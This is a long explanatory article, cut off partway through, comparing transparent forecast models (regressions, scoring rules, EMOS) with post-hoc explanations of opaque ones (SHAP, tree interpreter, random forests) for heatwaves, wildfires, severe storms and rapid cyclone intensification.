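# Intrinsic and post-hoc explainability in AI forecasts of extreme weather

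## What is the difference between an interpretable forecast model and an explained one?

Explainability in weather forecasting is the study of how people can find out why a machine-learned model produced a particular forecast. Many such models are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that a forecaster can see the inputs and outputs but the computation between them is too complex for a person to follow. Some researchers build models whose own structure, such as a short list of coefficients or rules, shows how they reached a forecast. Others keep the opaque model and, after training, apply a separate method that produces an account of its behaviour. The choice matters most for extreme weather, where someone may have to use a model's output to decide whether to warn the public.

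### Two kinds of AI forecast

A global AI weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, at points across the globe), computes the state a few hours later, and then uses that output as its next input. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one called AIFS, which became fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). An ensemble version followed, which computes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF reported that it improved on the best physics-based models by up to 20%, on a coarser grid. Second versions of both went live on 12 May 2026, according to ECMWF. The physics-based alternative, numerical weather prediction, solves the equations of the atmosphere on a computer. These AI models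 still depend on it, because they mostly learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model, and they start from the physics-based system's estimate of the current state.

A hazard model has a much narrower output, the probability or strength of one kind of event. In *From Black Box to Insight*, Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained several to give a yes-or-no prediction of whether a wildfire would occur on a given day, using cases from around the Mediterranean. The models receive 24 inputs covering the 30 days before. Half are fixed properties of the place, such as slope, forest cover and distance from roads, and the other half change daily, such as wind speed, humidity and soil moisture.

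Many hazard models take a numerical forecast as input. Numerical forecasts have systematic errors, and their grids are often too coarse for local use, so meteorological services correct them with a further statistical step. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) classes this step as post-processing. Severe storms are a typical use. One worked example in *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* (Flora and colleagues, 2024) predicts severe weather from the output of a numerical model with a grid fine enough to represent thunderstorms.

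Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that most explanation methods work on a single number. A wildfire model outputs one number, but AIFS outputs a value for every variable at every grid point. To explain an AIFS forecast, someone must therefore first choose a number, such as the average temperature over northern France on Thursday afternoon, and a different choice can bring out different features.

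### Why extremes are hard to forecast

Extreme weather gives a model few cases to learn from. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) searched a year of twice-daily data, covering all land outside Antarctica, for heat that beat the local record for the month by more than two standard deviations of that month's yearly maxima. They found 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. The worst events may also fall outside the range of the training data. The equations of a physics-based model do not change at the old record, but a relationship learned from a few decades of weather may not hold beyond it.

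Models that issue a single forecast can also miss extremes. Developers commonly train them to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this best is the average of all the plausible futures. If half of those futures put a city at 36°C and half at 42°C, the best single forecast is 39°C, and a warning threshold of 40°C is not reached. Such misses matter because early warning is one of the few things that can reduce deaths in events like the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, where many homes have no air conditioning.

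The newest AI ensembles forecast temperature better than the leading physics-based ensemble, even when temperatures break records. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They found that 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, against 9–17% and 11–21% for the AI ensembles. Van Velthoven and colleagues found an advantage for both heat and cold across four AI ensembles, and mixed results for wind.

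Both results are based on a single year, and the size of the gap depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. When Wessel and colleagues used weather stations instead of ECMWF's own analyses, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. The comparison is less settled for AI models that issue one forecast at a time. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that such models predict extremes too rarely, while the physics-based model predicts them more often and raises more false alarms, so the ranking depends on which error the score penalizes more. Skill also varies by hazard. In the case studies that McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) assembled in *Extreme Weather Bench*, AI models outlined areas of severe storms better than ECMWF's physics-based model but did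 worse on the wind speed of tropical cyclones at landfall in the Eastern Hemisphere.

### Reading the model or applying a second method

A forecast model is intrinsically interpretable if a person can read its reasoning from the trained model itself. People also call such a model transparent by design, or ante hoc. If someone must apply another method to expose the reasoning, that method's output is a post-hoc explanation.

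A correction technique called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) passes easily. Wessel and colleagues applied it to the physics-based forecasts in their comparison. It takes the mean *m* and the variance *s*² of the numerical ensemble, together with the day of the year *d*, and returns a bell-shaped distribution for the temperature, with mean μ and variance σ²:

μ = a + b·m + c₁·sin(2πd/365.25) + c₂·cos(2πd/365.25)

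σ² = γ + δ·s²

For one place and one lead time, these six coefficients are the whole model. Suppose, for illustration, that a = −1, b = 1.1 and the seasonal terms add up to zero. An ensemble mean of 34°C then becomes a forecast of 36.4°C. If γ = 1, δ = 0.75 and the ensemble variance is 4, the standard deviation is 2°C and the chance of passing 38°C is about 21%. Anyone with a calculator can trace that 21% back to the coefficients and the ensemble's mean and variance. In this example, the coefficients also imply that the numerical model runs too cool on hot days and that the error grows with the heat, which a forecaster can dispute.

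The neural networks among the wildfire models are not interpretable in this sense. A trained network is also a list of numbers that its owner can print, but a single weight does not stand for dryness or wind, and its effect depends on a great many other weights. Vu and colleagues therefore used SHAP, a post-hoc method that averages each input's marginal contribution over combinations of the other inputs. The resulting scores, one for each input on each of the 30 days, describe how the forecast depends on the inputs but do not make the network's internal workings any clearer.

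A readable model can also be used to explain another model post hoc. Someone might fit a small decision tree, called a surrogate, to imitate the outputs of a large network, and then read the tree. The tree is transparent, but the network still makes the forecast, so the forecast model is explained rather than interpretable. The value of the explanation depends on how well the tree imitates the network.

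### Local and global explanations

A local explanation addresses a single forecast, such as why the model flagged a particular hillside on a particular day in August. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many forecasts, such as which inputs matter most across a fire season. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe one common global method in *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science*. It shuffles the values of one input among the cases and measures how much the model's errors grow. The more they grow, the more the model relied on that input.

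Researchers often build a global explanation by averaging local ones. If they ignore the plus and minus signs of the scores, an input that raises the risk of fire looks the same as one that lowers it. Higgs and colleagues found that the sign most sharply distinguished one family of explanation methods from another.

The distinction also applies to transparent models. Six coefficients explain one EMOS forecast completely. But Wessel and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each grid cell and lead time, which comes to some 21 million coefficients over the 351,848 land cells and ten lead times of their evaluation. That is too many to read, so to learn how such a system behaves across a continent, a person has to map or average them, much as with the scores from a post-hoc method. Unlike those scores, the coefficients are the numbers that produce the forecasts.

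### Sensitivity and attribution

Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Attribution divides the forecast, or its difference from a reference forecast, among the inputs. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Science (TAI4ES) Summer School*, by McGovern, Chase and colleagues, distinguishes the two by their units: sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, and attribution has the units of the output alone. If a model identifies a thunderstorm in a satellite image, a forecaster would use sensitivity to find which small change to the image would most alter that result, and attribution to find which parts of the image led to it.

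The invented EMOS model's sensitivity to the ensemble mean is 1.1°C per degree, whatever the weather, but an attribution also depends on a reference input, often called the baseline. The ensemble mean of 34°C contributes 1.1 × (34 − 24) = 11°C to the forecast relative to a climatological average of 24°C, but only 1.1°C relative to yesterday's 33°C. When the ensemble mean equals the reference, it contributes nothing, although the model's sensitivity to it is unchanged. All these figures are correct, but each is incomplete without its reference.

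In a nonlinear model, the sensitivity of the forecast to each input changes with the state of the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues demonstrated the consequence on Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that meteorologists have long used as a simple model of chaotic weather. Its state circles around one of two lobes, and in the region between them a tiny change in *x* or *y* can determine which lobe comes next. A network trained to forecast the system was, correctly, most sensitive to *x* and *y* in that region. Yet a simple attribution method, which multiplies each input by its sensitivity, gave *x* and *y* almost no credit there, because both were close to the reference value of zero. Meteorologists were familiar with sensitivity well before neural networks arrived, since the adjoint models of numerical weather prediction compute it.

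### Faithfulness and physical plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and physically plausible to the degree that it agrees with known atmospheric physics. People easily confuse the two because a meteorologist can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but can't judge its faithfulness that way.

About a third of the land surface temperatures in the Mediterranean wildfire dataset are missing, and the original processing filled the gaps with zeros. Because the temperatures are in kelvin, each gap became a reading of absolute zero. Vu and colleagues noticed this and substituted average values. If they had not, and a network had learned to use the zeros to predict fire, a faithful explanation would have shown that the network treated ground at −273°C as affecting the risk of wildfire. That relationship is physically absurd,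 and the developers would need to know that the network had learned it.

An explanation that seems plausible but is wrong is more dangerous. For example, an explanation that attributes a fire warning to dry air and strong wind agrees with what forecasters know, but may still misdescribe how the network produced the warning. Higgs and colleagues warn of this, and add that experts can disagree about what is physically reasonable. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's criticism that many post-hoc methods are presented as explaining a model's reasoning but only provide summary statistics about its predictions.

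A transparent model mostly removes the first worry, since the coefficients a person reads are the ones used to compute the forecast. The second worry remains, because a regression with two closely related inputs can give one of them a coefficient with the wrong sign and still forecast well. An opaque model can also forecast accurately without getting the physics right. The Lorenz-63 network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, but its sensitivities could differ most from those of the true equations in the places where it forecast best.

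### Unsettled words

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Yang and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, and their survey of "interpretable" machine learning covers post-hoc methods as well as transparent models. Higgs and colleagues, following Flora and colleagues, reserve "interpretability" for what a person can understand directly from a model and its components, and "explainability" for the approximate understanding of a black box that post-hoc methods provide.

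Other authors define these terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used general review, describes interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and explainability as an active one, something a model does to clarify its workings. *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis* (2021) distinguishes transparency, interpretability and explainability. It defines transparency as access to a model's components and explainability as the result of adding expert knowledge to an interpretable model. In *Explainable AI* (2024), from an ECMWF training course, Prieto Nemesio and Clare call a method explainable if experts in the field can understand why it predicted a result. EMOS is explainable by that definition, but it is interpretable as Flora and colleagues use the term, so it needs no explanation. A study's title or abstract is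 therefore a poor guide to whether it used an interpretable model or explained a model afterwards.

Forecasters use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently from the technical sense. The summer-school material by McGovern and colleagues reports interviews with 14 forecasters of the US National Weather Service about AI guidance on hail and storm type. They called guidance "interpretable" if it had a clear display that they could take in quickly, and "explainable" if they could put it into plain words for a colleague or an emergency manager. The sample is small, but the answers show that a developer could deliver a model that is interpretable in the technical sense and still disappoint forecasters who had asked for an interpretable one.

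Researchers who accept the same test still disagree about how to classify some models. Vu and colleagues classify random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as intrinsically interpretable, and say that networks with attention, a mechanism that weights some inputs above others, can be too. O'Loughlin and colleagues list random forests among the opaque models to which scientists typically apply post-hoc methods.

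## How do simple transparent models forecast extreme weather?

The simplest transparent models forecast by adding weighted inputs or applying a short list of rules. Higgs and colleagues give linear regression and decision trees as examples. Forecasters still depend on these old models. The US National Hurricane Center uses several to estimate whether a tropical cyclone is about to strengthen suddenly, which is one of the hardest problems in forecasting.

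### Weighted sums

Linear regression forecasts a quantity *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Training finds the coefficients β that minimize the squared errors over past cases. Suppose a model forecasts the change in a cyclone's wind speed over the next 24 hours, in knots, as 3 + 6*h* − 5*s*. Here *h* is the heat stored in the upper ocean and *s* is wind shear, the difference in wind between the lower and upper atmosphere, which tends to pull a cyclone apart. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. If *h* = 1.5 and *s* = −1, the forecast is 3 + 9 + 5 = 17 knots. A forecaster can see that the warm ocean contributed 9 knots and the weak shear 5. If the shear value looks wrong, the forecaster can correct it and recalculate the forecast.

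This does not work well for a yes-or-no event, because a weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1 and a probability cannot. Logistic regression therefore applies the sum to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

In an invented model, the log-odds of a heatwave are −4 + 1.2a + 0.8b, where *a* is the strength of the anticyclone over the region and *b* is the dryness of the soil, both in standard deviations. With a = 2 and b = 1, the log-odds are −0.8, giving a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.8) = 0.31. With the same anticyclone over soil of average dryness (b = 0), the log-odds are −1.6 and the probability is 0.17. Each unit of dryness adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

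One unit of dryness multiplies the odds by 2.2 in all weather, but the resulting change in probability varies. Under an average anticyclone (a = 0), it raises the probability from 1.8% to 3.9%, a gain of about two percentage points instead of fourteen. The coefficient of 0.8 can easily be mistaken for a fixed amount of extra risk.

### Trees, curves and points

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests. For the same heatwaves, a tree might first test whether *a* is above 1.5. If it is not, the forecast is 2%. If it is, the tree tests whether *b* is above 0.5, and the forecast is 35% if so and 12% if not. Each percentage is the share of past days in that group that had a heatwave. Training picks the tests that best separate heatwave days from other days. The forecaster can follow the path today's weather takes through the tests. In this tree, dryness matters only under a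 strong anticyclone, a relationship that the logistic model cannot represent.

A single tree also has disadvantages. The forecast jumps from 2% to at least 12% when *a* moves from 1.49 to 1.51. Each test also splits the data, and extremes are rare, so after three or four tests a group may contain only a handful of heatwaves. A few more years of data could therefore produce a different tree. The tree-based weather studies in Yang and colleagues' survey all combine many trees, which makes the forecast more stable but leaves no single path to read.

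An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each coefficient with a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The forecaster looks up today's value of each input on its curve and adds the heights. Curves help when the risk is highest at moderate values of an input, because a curve can peak in the middle, while a coefficient can only make the risk rise or fall steadily. In *Statistical prediction of tropical cyclone rapid intensification with an explainable AI*, Horinouchi, Yanase and colleagues (2025) suggest that good prediction depends on handling inputs such as current wind speed, which favour sudden strengthening at moderate values.

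An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds its curves from very small decision trees. Training cycles through the inputs for thousands of rounds. At each step, it fits a small tree on one input to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of that tree to the input's curve. Since each tree uses a single input, all the trees for that input add up to one graph. Developers can also include terms for chosen pairs of inputs, each of which a forecaster reads as a coloured grid. Without a pair term, a given level of dryness shifts the log-odds by the same amount under every anticyclone, as in logistic regression. Among self-explaining weather and climate models, Yang and colleagues' survey covers linear models, trees and networks with attention, but lists no additive models.

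A scoring rule gives points for each condition that a case meets and compares the total with a threshold. (Forecasters also use the term for a measure of forecast quality.) The simplest kind gives one point per condition. *A new method for predicting hurricane rapid intensification based on co-occurring environmental parameters* (2024) proposes a rule of this kind, which makes a yes-or-no forecast from a count of environmental predictors. A forecaster could apply it by hand. But a plain count treats every condition as equally important, and a value barely inside its range gets the same point as an ideal one.

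### The Hurricane Center's regressions

Rapid intensification usually means a cyclone's maximum sustained wind increases by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in 24 hours. In *Statistical Modeling of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification*, a review for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, Kaplan, DeMaria and colleagues (2025) report that errors in intensity forecasts for these storms are nearly twice the average. They also rank statistical models that give a probability of rapid intensification among the most skilful tools available.

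The oldest part of this guidance is the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme (SHIPS), a linear regression that forecasts the change in wind speed. *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting* (Ganesh S., Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses its 21 standard predictors, which describe the storm's present state, its recent behaviour, and the ocean and atmosphere around it. The developers of SHIPS choose the predictors partly from experience and recompute the coefficients every year. The National Hurricane Center calls this type of model "statistical-dynamical". Its structure is statistical, but some inputs are forecasts from a physics-based model (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

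A companion model, the SHIPS rapid intensification index, gives the probability that the wind will rise by at least 25, 30 or 35 knots within a day. According to *Benchmarking Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification with Satellite Images and Attention-based Deep Models* (2019), people selected about 20 candidate predictors by judgement, and the final version for each ocean basin used fewer than ten. The index uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the predictors that best separates past cases of rapid intensification from the rest. A forecaster can read its weights much as they would read logistic coefficients. Later versions used logistic regression and a Bayesian method. Developers of the logistic version then added four to six predictors from satellite microwave observations. These inputs improved its performance in the Atlantic by 53.5% to 103%, with no change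 to the form of the model.

The Center now combines these models. Kaplan and colleagues describe a consensus called SCON, which averages the discriminant, Bayesian and logistic probabilities, and a separate model called DTOPS, which turns single-valued forecasts into a probability. SDCON, the average of SCON and DTOPS, went into operation before the 2024 season. In an evaluation over the 2020 to 2024 Atlantic seasons, it was more reliable and more skilful than either one alone. If both steps are plain averages, the original discriminant index has a weight of one sixth in the final probability and DTOPS has a weight of one half. The averaging is easy to follow, but a forecaster who wants to know why SDCON gives 45% has to trace four models.

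These models are one of several sources of advice. Cangialosi and colleagues report that 2025 was the first season in which the Center used AI-based models in real-time operations, and that its official forecasts predicted rapid intensification better than the model guidance did. The Center counts an intensity forecast as skilful only if its error is smaller than that of Decay-SHIFOR5, an even simpler statistical model. Decay-SHIFOR5 forecasts intensity from climatology and the storm's recent behaviour, with an allowance for weakening over land.

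Forecasters use similar methods in the western North Pacific. *An Operational Rapid Intensification Prediction Aid for the Western North Pacific* describes aids for the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center, one of which uses linear discriminant analysis. In *Probabilistic Predictions on TC Rapid Intensification*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a logistic regression on typhoons from 2021 to 2023. Its seven inputs included humidity, upper-level divergence and available ocean heat. At 24 hours it detected 78% of rapid intensification events, with a false-alarm figure of 0.32. The test had only 54 cases, 12 of them positive, so another season of storms could easily change these results.

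Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in the same region in *Causal-prior-constrained deep learning for rapid-intensification warning*. They built SHIPS-style models from data for 2000–2017 and evaluated them on 3,004 forecasts for 131 storms between 2020 and 2024. Rapid intensification followed in 7.4% of cases. Their main measure is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of a constant forecast of the long-term frequency. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect model has a skill score of 1, and a model that only matches the constant forecast has a skill score of 0. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen case of rapid intensification received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it.

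| Model | Brier skill score | Ranking score | Cases detected | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis, 12 predictors, average ocean heat for the season | 0.105 | 0.820 | 35% | 69% |
| Discriminant analysis, 12 predictors, daily ocean heat | 0.095 | 0.813 | 47% | 72% |
| Discriminant analysis, 21 predictors | 0.098 | 0.813 | 73% | 81% |
| Logistic regression, balanced classes | −2.074 | 0.826 | 65% | 77% |

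The discriminant models have limited skill. The version with 21 predictors detected twice as many cases as the first, mostly because it issued many more warnings. Skill also varied a lot from year to year. The first model scored 0.200 in 2020 and 0.036 in 2022. These models are reconstructions for the Pacific, so their scores do not measure the skill of the Hurricane Center's own guidance. Li and colleagues' deep-learning ensemble scored 0.259.

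Of the four models, the logistic regression ranked the storms best, but its probabilities were too high to use. Li and colleagues had balanced the classes by weighting the rare cases of rapid intensification to count as much in training as all the others together. In logistic regression, this mainly raises the intercept β₀. When 8% of cases are positive, the intercept rises by about 2.4, which turns a true chance of 8% into a forecast of 50%. Li and colleagues included the model as an uncalibrated reference, and a developer could correct most of the error by subtracting 2.4 from the intercept. But a forecaster who checked only whether each coefficient made physical sense would not have found the problem. Rebalancing can still help a model tell the storms apart. Horinouchi and colleagues found that ordinary linear regression predicts rapid intensification well if the training data contain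 a larger share of such cases.

### A score built from 73 conditions

Horinouchi and colleagues' own model, WRPS1, is a scoring rule for the western North Pacific with more structure than a plain count. Each condition sets ranges for several predictors at once, such as "shear below 15 knots and current wind between 45 and 75 knots" (an invented example). A condition has the value 1 if the storm meets every part of it and 0 otherwise. The score is a weighted sum of these values, and a formula converts it to a probability. The team found the conditions with an AI method called Wide Learning, but running the finished model doesn't require that method.

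WRPS1 has twelve predictors. Four describe the storm: its current wind, the change in that wind over the past six hours, the gap between the current wind and the strongest its surroundings could support, and how uneven its cloud-top temperatures are. The other eight are ocean heat, shear, low-level rotation, humidity near the surface, distance to land and the air temperature at three upper levels. According to Li and colleagues, the published model has 73 conditions, of which 18 raise the score for rapid intensification and 55 lower it. This imbalance is sensible because rapid intensification happens less than a tenth of the time.

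Joint conditions let the model capture moderate values and combinations without curves. Horinouchi and colleagues also calculate how much each predictor contributed to a storm's score, so a forecaster can see what helped or hindered that storm. Any such calculation needs a convention for dividing weight between predictors, because if a storm meets a joint condition on shear and wind, the model does not determine how much of the weight belongs to shear. A person can check any single condition at a glance, but few people could look at a storm and estimate the sum of 73 of them.

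WRPS1 is unusually easy to audit because its rules are published. Li and colleagues rebuilt it from the printed list, checked every condition and weight, and found that one row duplicated another and that two different conditions had the same number. They had much less success rebuilding a published deep-learning scheme for the same task. Its released code differed from its description, and no version they built came near the reported combination of high detection and few false alarms.

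The rebuilt WRPS1 had a Brier skill score of 0.143 on 2,892 of the test forecasts. The discriminant analyses scored lower with the same twelve predictors, which suggests that the joint conditions help. But the comparison favours WRPS1, because its developers used data up to 2021 and the test began in 2020. Horinouchi and colleagues also compared WRPS1 with linear discriminant analysis and report that it performs well without needing a forecast of the storm's track.

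### Problems with reading coefficients

People often say that models like these explain themselves. That is true of the arithmetic, but less true of what each coefficient means.

Weights are hard to interpret when inputs are closely related, because many different combinations of weights can fit the data about equally well. Suppose the heatwave model included a second measure of drought, *c*, the shortage of rain over the past month, which nearly always equalled the soil dryness *b* in the training data. The formula −4 + 1.2a + 2.0b − 1.2c would then fit the data about as well as the original, −4 + 1.2a + 0.8b. Both give 0.31 when a = 2 and b = c = 1, but a forecaster who read the new formula would conclude that a lack of rain prevents heatwaves. Training on a slightly different set of years could change which formula the fit produces.

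This also affects forecasts when the inputs stop moving together. If a hot, windy spell dries the soil quickly after a month of normal rain, so that a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0, the first formula gives 50% and the second gives 92%. Past data gave no basis for choosing between them, and their forecasts differ most in the kind of unusual conditions that can come before an extreme.

Three of the twelve predictors in Li and colleagues' reconstruction are air temperatures at the neighbouring pressure levels of 150, 200 and 250 hPa. They had no data at 150 or 250 hPa, so they calculated those temperatures from the ones at 200 and 300 hPa. As a result, any two of the three predictors determine the third exactly. The forecasts may still be good, but the individual temperature coefficients are meaningless because infinitely many sets of them would produce identical forecasts.

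Engineered inputs can also make the sign of a coefficient misleading. The same list of predictors includes the current wind, *V*, and the gap between the potential intensity and the current wind, *P* − *V*. In a hypothetical logistic model with the terms 0.02*V* + 0.03(*P* − *V*), the coefficient of *V* is positive, yet a stronger wind can lower the forecast probability of rapid intensification. If the wind increases by 10 knots and the potential intensity stays the same, the first term rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.3. The coefficient of *V* gives the effect of a stronger wind only when *P* − *V* is held fixed, which requires the potential intensity to rise by the same amount as the wind.

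Developers sometimes use principal component analysis to replace many correlated inputs with a smaller set of uncorrelated mixtures. Yang and colleagues describe one example, a logistic regression for extreme rainfall in the United States by Herman and Schumacher (2018). A coefficient on a mixture of hundreds of values is hard to interpret by itself, but because each mixture is a weighted sum, a developer can convert the coefficients back into weights on the original variables and map them. Herman and Schumacher's maps showed that along the Pacific coast, where large weather systems cause most extreme rain, the regression relied on the numerical model's own rainfall forecast. In the central United States, where thunderstorms matter more, moisture and instability were more important. The maps also showed where the numerical model tended to put rain in the wrong place.

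SHIPS is also only partly transparent. A forecaster can follow every step from the predicted shear to the predicted wind, but the shear comes from a global physics-based model that nobody can follow by hand. If that model misplaces an upper-level trough, the forecaster can't detect the error from the regression coefficients.

The hardest mistake to avoid is treating a coefficient as a causal effect. Li and colleagues tried to estimate causal effects with regressions that adjusted for variables chosen from a causal graph. They found that a core one standard deviation warmer was associated with 4.8 knots less strengthening over the next day, but with odds of rapid intensification about 1.14 times as high. The negative coefficient probably arises because a warm core marks a storm that is already strong and so has more wind to lose. Li and colleagues note that their measure of strengthening subtracts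 the current wind. Treating −4.8 as a causal effect would imply that a warm core weakens a cyclone, when it actually accompanies the low central pressure that drives the winds.

Causal estimates also depend on which other variables the analyst adjusts for. In Li and colleagues' main estimate, one standard deviation more ocean heat around the storm adds 7.0 knots, but the estimate ranged from 3.4 to 8.9 knots across the versions of the causal graph they considered admissible. These figures all rely on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both the ocean and the storm.

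Ganesh S. and colleagues used causal methods more modestly, to choose predictors for SHIPS. Starting from 214 candidates for Atlantic storms, they discarded those whose correlation with intensity change disappeared once they accounted for other variables, and kept those that passed this test in at least four of seven splits of the data. Linear regressions on these predictors forecast unseen storms better than regressions on predictors chosen by correlation alone, especially less than three days ahead. This is good evidence that selecting by correlation lets in predictors with no direct link to intensity. But Ganesh S. and colleagues warn against treating the selected predictors as the true drivers of a storm. When they tested six of the new predictors in the operational version of SHIPS, only three improved the forecasts.

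## Do random forests and attention networks count as transparent?

Surveys of explainable forecasting, including those by Vu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, often class random forests and attention networks with linear regression as models that people can read directly. A person can inspect the decision trees in a forest and the weight an attention network computes for each input, but it is less clear that these show how the model reached its forecast.

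### How a forest combines its trees

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (Hill, Schumacher and Jirak, 2022) describes one from Colorado State University. For each day from four to eight days ahead, it gives the probability of severe weather within 40 km of a given point in the United States. Severe weather here means a tornado, hail more than 2.5 cm across or a thunderstorm gust above 93 km/h.

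The training algorithm builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases. At every branching point, it draws a random subset of the inputs and splits the cases on whichever one best separates severe weather from the rest. A branch ends when it reaches a maximum depth or has too few cases left to split. To make a forecast, the model runs the new case through every tree. Each tree bases its prediction on the past cases that ended up in the same final group, and the forest averages these predictions.

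Random forests average many trees because single trees are unstable. According to *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (2024), a single tree is simple to interpret if it is shallow, but individual trees tend to overfit their training data. Forests overcome this by combining many deep trees, but the depth and number of trees also make a forest hard to interpret.

A person can still follow one path through one tree and understand each test, but which tests appear is partly luck. The Colorado State forest has 5,292 inputs (12 weather variables at 9 times and 49 grid points). At each branching point, training considers only a random subset of about 73 of them, the square root of the total. A tree might therefore test the convective available potential energy (CAPE, a measure of how strongly air will rise in a storm) at a point 110 km to the north-east, six hours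 into the forecast day. CAPE at the neighbouring point would usually have worked almost as well, and another tree may use it instead.

The average of many trees is much harder to follow than a single tree. Vu and colleagues' random forest for wildfires has 100 trees with no limit on depth. If each path has 15 tests, a single forecast depends on the results of 1,500 tests. To find out how slightly drier air would change the forecast, a person would have to trace all 100 paths again, because any test whose result changes sends the case down a different branch. A forest has no equivalent of a regression coefficient, which would show the effect directly.

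Simpler inputs make the individual tests in a random forest easier to understand, but the forecast is still an average over many deep trees. Hill and colleagues also averaged each variable over the 49 grid points, which cut the inputs to 108, and found no statistically significant loss of skill in six-day forecasts. A test on the region's average CAPE makes more sense to a forecaster than a test on CAPE at one distant point.

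Boosted trees, such as those built by the XGBoost software, are even harder to interpret than random forests. Each tree only corrects the errors left by earlier trees and means little alone, whereas a tree in a random forest is a complete forecast model, if a poor one. How readable a boosted model is depends on how many inputs each tree can combine. The explainable boosting machine allows one input per tree, so its trees add up to one curve per input. Vu and colleagues' XGBoost trees can be six tests deep, so a single tree can make the effect of wind depend on five other inputs, and the model can't be reduced to such curves.

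### Importance scores and decompositions

Developers usually summarize a forest with importance scores. Hill and colleagues used Gini importance, which they describe as the number of times the trees split on an input, weighted by the number of training cases at each split. If a tree splits 10,000 cases on CAPE and later splits 2,000 of them on wind shear, CAPE scores five times as high as wind shear. Standard software also accounts for how well each split separates the classes. The score is global and has no sign, so one cannot tell from a high score for CAPE whether more CAPE raises or lowers the forecast.

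Herman and Schumacher (2018) used both logistic regression and random forests to forecast extreme rainfall. They could map the regression coefficients, each of which had a location and a sign showing whether the predictor raised or lowered the forecast probability. For the random forests they used Gini importance, which does not show the direction of a predictor's effect.

A decomposition can explain a single forecast. In 2022, Loken and colleagues applied a program called tree interpreter to forests that predict severe weather for the next day. Yang and colleagues report that the forests relied on different inputs for different hazards, in ways that made physical sense. Tree interpreter follows a case down a tree and records how the share of severe cases changes at each test. Suppose 5% of all the training cases in a tree were severe. After a test on CAPE the share is 12%, after a test on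 shear it is 30%, and after a second test on CAPE it is 26%. Shear then contributes +18 percentage points and CAPE contributes +7 − 4 = +3. Together with the starting 5%, they make 26%. The program averages these figures over all *J* trees:

forecast = (1/J) Σⱼ startⱼ + Σₖ [(1/J) Σⱼ contributionⱼₖ]

where *j* counts the trees and *k* the inputs. The sum reproduces the forecast exactly, which many explanations of neural networks do not manage.

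However, the division between the inputs depends on the order of the tests. Suppose CAPE and shear are each high half the time, independently, and severe weather occurs exactly when both are high. On a day when both are high, the forecast from a tree that tests CAPE first rises from 25% to 50% and then to 100%, so CAPE gets 25 points and shear gets 50. A tree that tests shear first makes identical forecasts but gives shear 25 points and CAPE 50. This is a known flaw of tree interpreter, which tends to give more credit to tests near the end of a path. SHAP averages over the possible orders and would give each input 37.5 points.

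The case for calling random forests intrinsic is weak, as the two studies Vu and colleagues cite for it show. In one, Loken and colleagues needed tree interpreter. Vu and colleagues cite the other, a wildfire study by Cilli and colleagues (2022), again in their next paragraph as an example of SHAP, a post-hoc method.

### What the explanations of the Colorado State forests showed

*Insights from Machine Learning-Based Forecasts of Convective Hazards and Environments* (Mazurek, 2025) reports the largest test of tree interpreter on a working forecast system, decomposing two years of daily forecasts from the Colorado State forests. Forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center have used this system since at least early 2022, and it became fully operational in spring 2024. The versions that forecast tornadoes, hail and wind separately use 15 weather variables, and tree interpreter produces 6,615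 contributions for each forecast at each grid point. These are too many to interpret one by one, so Mazurek summed them over grid points and times to get one map per variable.

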